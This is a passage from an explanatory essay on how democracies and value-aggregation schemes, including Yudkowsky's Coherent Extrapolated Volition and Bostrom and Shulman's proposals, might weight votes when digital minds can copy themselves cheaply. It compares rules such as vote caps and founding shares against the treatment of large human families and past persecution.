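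The objection to making copies share one vote is that they can become very different from the original. One of a hundred copies might live for another fifty years, change careers and disagree with the original about everything, yet have a hundredth of her neighbour's influence because of something that happened before she existed. If copies gained larger votes as they became more different, a patient group could copy itself now and collect the votes later. A group could also avoid the rule by designing new minds that share its opinions but aren't copies of anyone.

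Fixing each group's share at its founding level removes the reward for births as well as copies, but the population can change until the shares are far out of date, as in Lebanon and India. Making votes hereditary would create inequality within a group. If a couple's two votes pass to their children, an only child has two votes, while each of ten siblings has a fifth of a vote.

A founding share could instead be a share of resources. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that existing humanity should control perhaps 10 percent of the accessible universe's resources and wealth. Even a tiny share might satisfy most human wishes. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving humans 0.01 percent and leaving the rest to digital minds that can get far more wellbeing from it. A utilitarian would think this almost ideal, and an ordinary human might find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything.

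Such a bargain might not survive once digital minds greatly outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. But they ask whether it is wrong to design people's preferences to secure their consent.

Governments could leave votes equal but limit the creation of new voters. Making creators set aside money for each new mind would protect welfare budgets better than it would protect elections, because a billionaire could pay for a million supporters. Giving everyone the same quota would prevent that, but even a quota of one copy each nearly doubles the group's share in the table. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such restrictions would infringe reproductive liberty if governments applied them to humans.

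### Bargaining between worldviews

People could also bargain over a decision instead of counting votes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a reference site about AI safety, discusses Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for competing moral views have limited influence and can use it on the decisions they care about most. A small minority who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could probably prevent it this way, since few others would care much about being cruel.

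The outcome depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. Suppose that a random delegate would then become dictator, and that one delegate in 100 sincerely wants to make everyone else miserable. For the other 99, a good future is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0 and the misery is worth −100. Without a deal, they can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do slightly better by accepting a deal that gave them nothing, so one malicious delegate could take the whole future. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and agrees that a random dictator must not be the fallback.

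Someone must also decide how many delegates each worldview gets. If the number depends on headcount, a group can again gain delegates by copying its members. If every worldview gets the same number, a church can gain delegates by splitting into two churches with almost identical creeds. Tideman's criterion is more relevant here, because the creeds are multiplying instead of the voters. Delegates could also have influence in proportion to their bargaining power, but Shulman and Bostrom think that comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'".

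### Counting only people alive at the start

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for a very powerful AI that would make later headcounts unnecessary. The AI would work out what people now alive would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, then act where those wishes agreed. For example, if almost everyone wanted to avoid extinction but disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI would prevent extinction and not intervene over toppings.

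Yudkowsky thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting instructions. Arbital defends counting only the living partly because it is a *Schelling point*, an option so obvious that people can settle on it without negotiating. The dead can't object to being left out. If the living, after enough thought, would want to respect the wishes of the dead or protect animals, the AI would do that anyway.

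Once the AI had fixed its list of people, a group could gain nothing by making copies. But a group that knew the date in advance could copy itself the day before. An earlier date would prevent this, though someone would then have to explain why growth before that date counted and later growth didn't. For example, a church that had doubled its share of the population over the previous century would keep its gain.

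A comment on Arbital's page disputes that the living are the obvious group to count. Its examples are a rich woman who wants to weight people by their current influence, an old-fashioned man who wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children who wants to count future generations. Each has an argument for the rule that suits them. Equal weight for the living would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it might create the conflict it was meant to prevent.

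Counting only the living also excludes minds that don't exist yet. Arbital considers the possibility that 90 percent of people would want to own artificial people as slaves even after reflection. As a safeguard, it suggests that the AI should also work out what the project's contributors would want after reflection, and use those wishes as a veto on the result. This would protect the artificial people only if the contributors were kinder than everyone else. It would also give the contributors a power nobody else had, although the proposal began by denying the programmers a larger vote.

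### Rules for AI voters

Goldstein and Salib suggest that an AI designed to do what a particular person wants might get no vote, because its vote would only duplicate that person's. For AIs with their own preferences, they say the law could cap AIs' total share of the vote, limit AI reproduction, require new AIs to differ randomly in their political views, or require AI makers to give them basic liberal values.

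A cap would keep AIs from outvoting humans, but one group of AIs could still outvote the rest by copying itself. In the table, the copying group ends up with the entire fifth of the votes available to copies. A cap could also make votes very unequal. If AIs made up 99.9 percent of the population and had a fifth of the votes, one human's vote would count as much as about 4,000 AI votes. That would be hard to defend if AIs could suffer under the laws that humans passed.

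Random variation in new AIs' political views would make them less reliable supporters of the party that pays for them. Suppose a party pays for 1,000 new AIs, each with a 55 percent chance of supporting it. The party can expect 550 votes and its opponents 450, so its advantage grows by only 100. Each vote of advantage costs ten times as much as it would with exact copies. But choosing people's political convictions by lottery is a strange way to treat them. Giving every new AI liberal values avoids the lottery, but then the state chooses the values of new voters.

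Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution, so that a group couldn't copy its way to a majority and repeal them. They think everyone should prefer such rules to a copying race, which would be costly, have an uncertain winner and might destroy democracy. That argument is most persuasive before anyone has a lead. They don't choose among the proposals, because the best rule depends partly on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally.

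An AI's interests can still count if its vote is limited. Sebo distinguishes *stakeholders*, whose interests a decision should take into account, from *participants*, who help make it. Human children are stakeholders without a vote. A copy with a hundredth of a vote could likewise have full legal protection against deletion or abuse. But Christiano's argument is a reason to doubt that such protection would be enough, since voters might misjudge what the copy needed or put their own interests first.

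### Large families are a different case

Bostrom and Shulman's argument for changing the rules concerns minds that someone can produce quickly and cheaply, and that reliably support a cause. Human children don't fit this description because they take years to raise and, as Goldstein and Salib note, parents have little control over the details of their children's politics. Even among the Amish, some children leave the community, and few couples seem to have children to win votes.

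Siblings aren't copies of one another. They have different friends and jobs, and one may hear an argument that the others never do. A shared upbringing makes their opinions more alike, but newspapers, universities and trade unions have the same effect on people. A law that gave people smaller votes for thinking like their parents would also have to cover people without siblings. If it applied only to large families, it would punish people for having brothers and sisters.

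If a group keeps its children by making it hard to leave, protecting their freedom to leave would be fairer than giving its members' votes less weight, which would also penalize those who had stayed by choice.

Fear of other groups' numbers has often led to persecution. In 1890, when Mississippi's population was nearly 58 percent Black, white politicians wrote a state constitution with a poll tax and a literacy test that kept most Black citizens from voting for decades. In Myanmar, Buddhist nationalists warned that Muslims, who were about 4 percent of the population, would take over the country. Authorities limited Rohingya Muslim couples in parts of Rakhine State to two children, and in 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019 began his manifesto by complaining about birth rates.

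Shulman and Bostrom warn that people who want to privilege humans over digital minds should first examine similar positions once used to justify oppression. They ask whether such a privilege would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They test a rule by asking whether it would also be fair for humans. A limit on votes for copies could pass this test if it also applied to a human who could duplicate herself overnight. A limit on Amish votes would fail because the Amish have children in the same way as everyone else.
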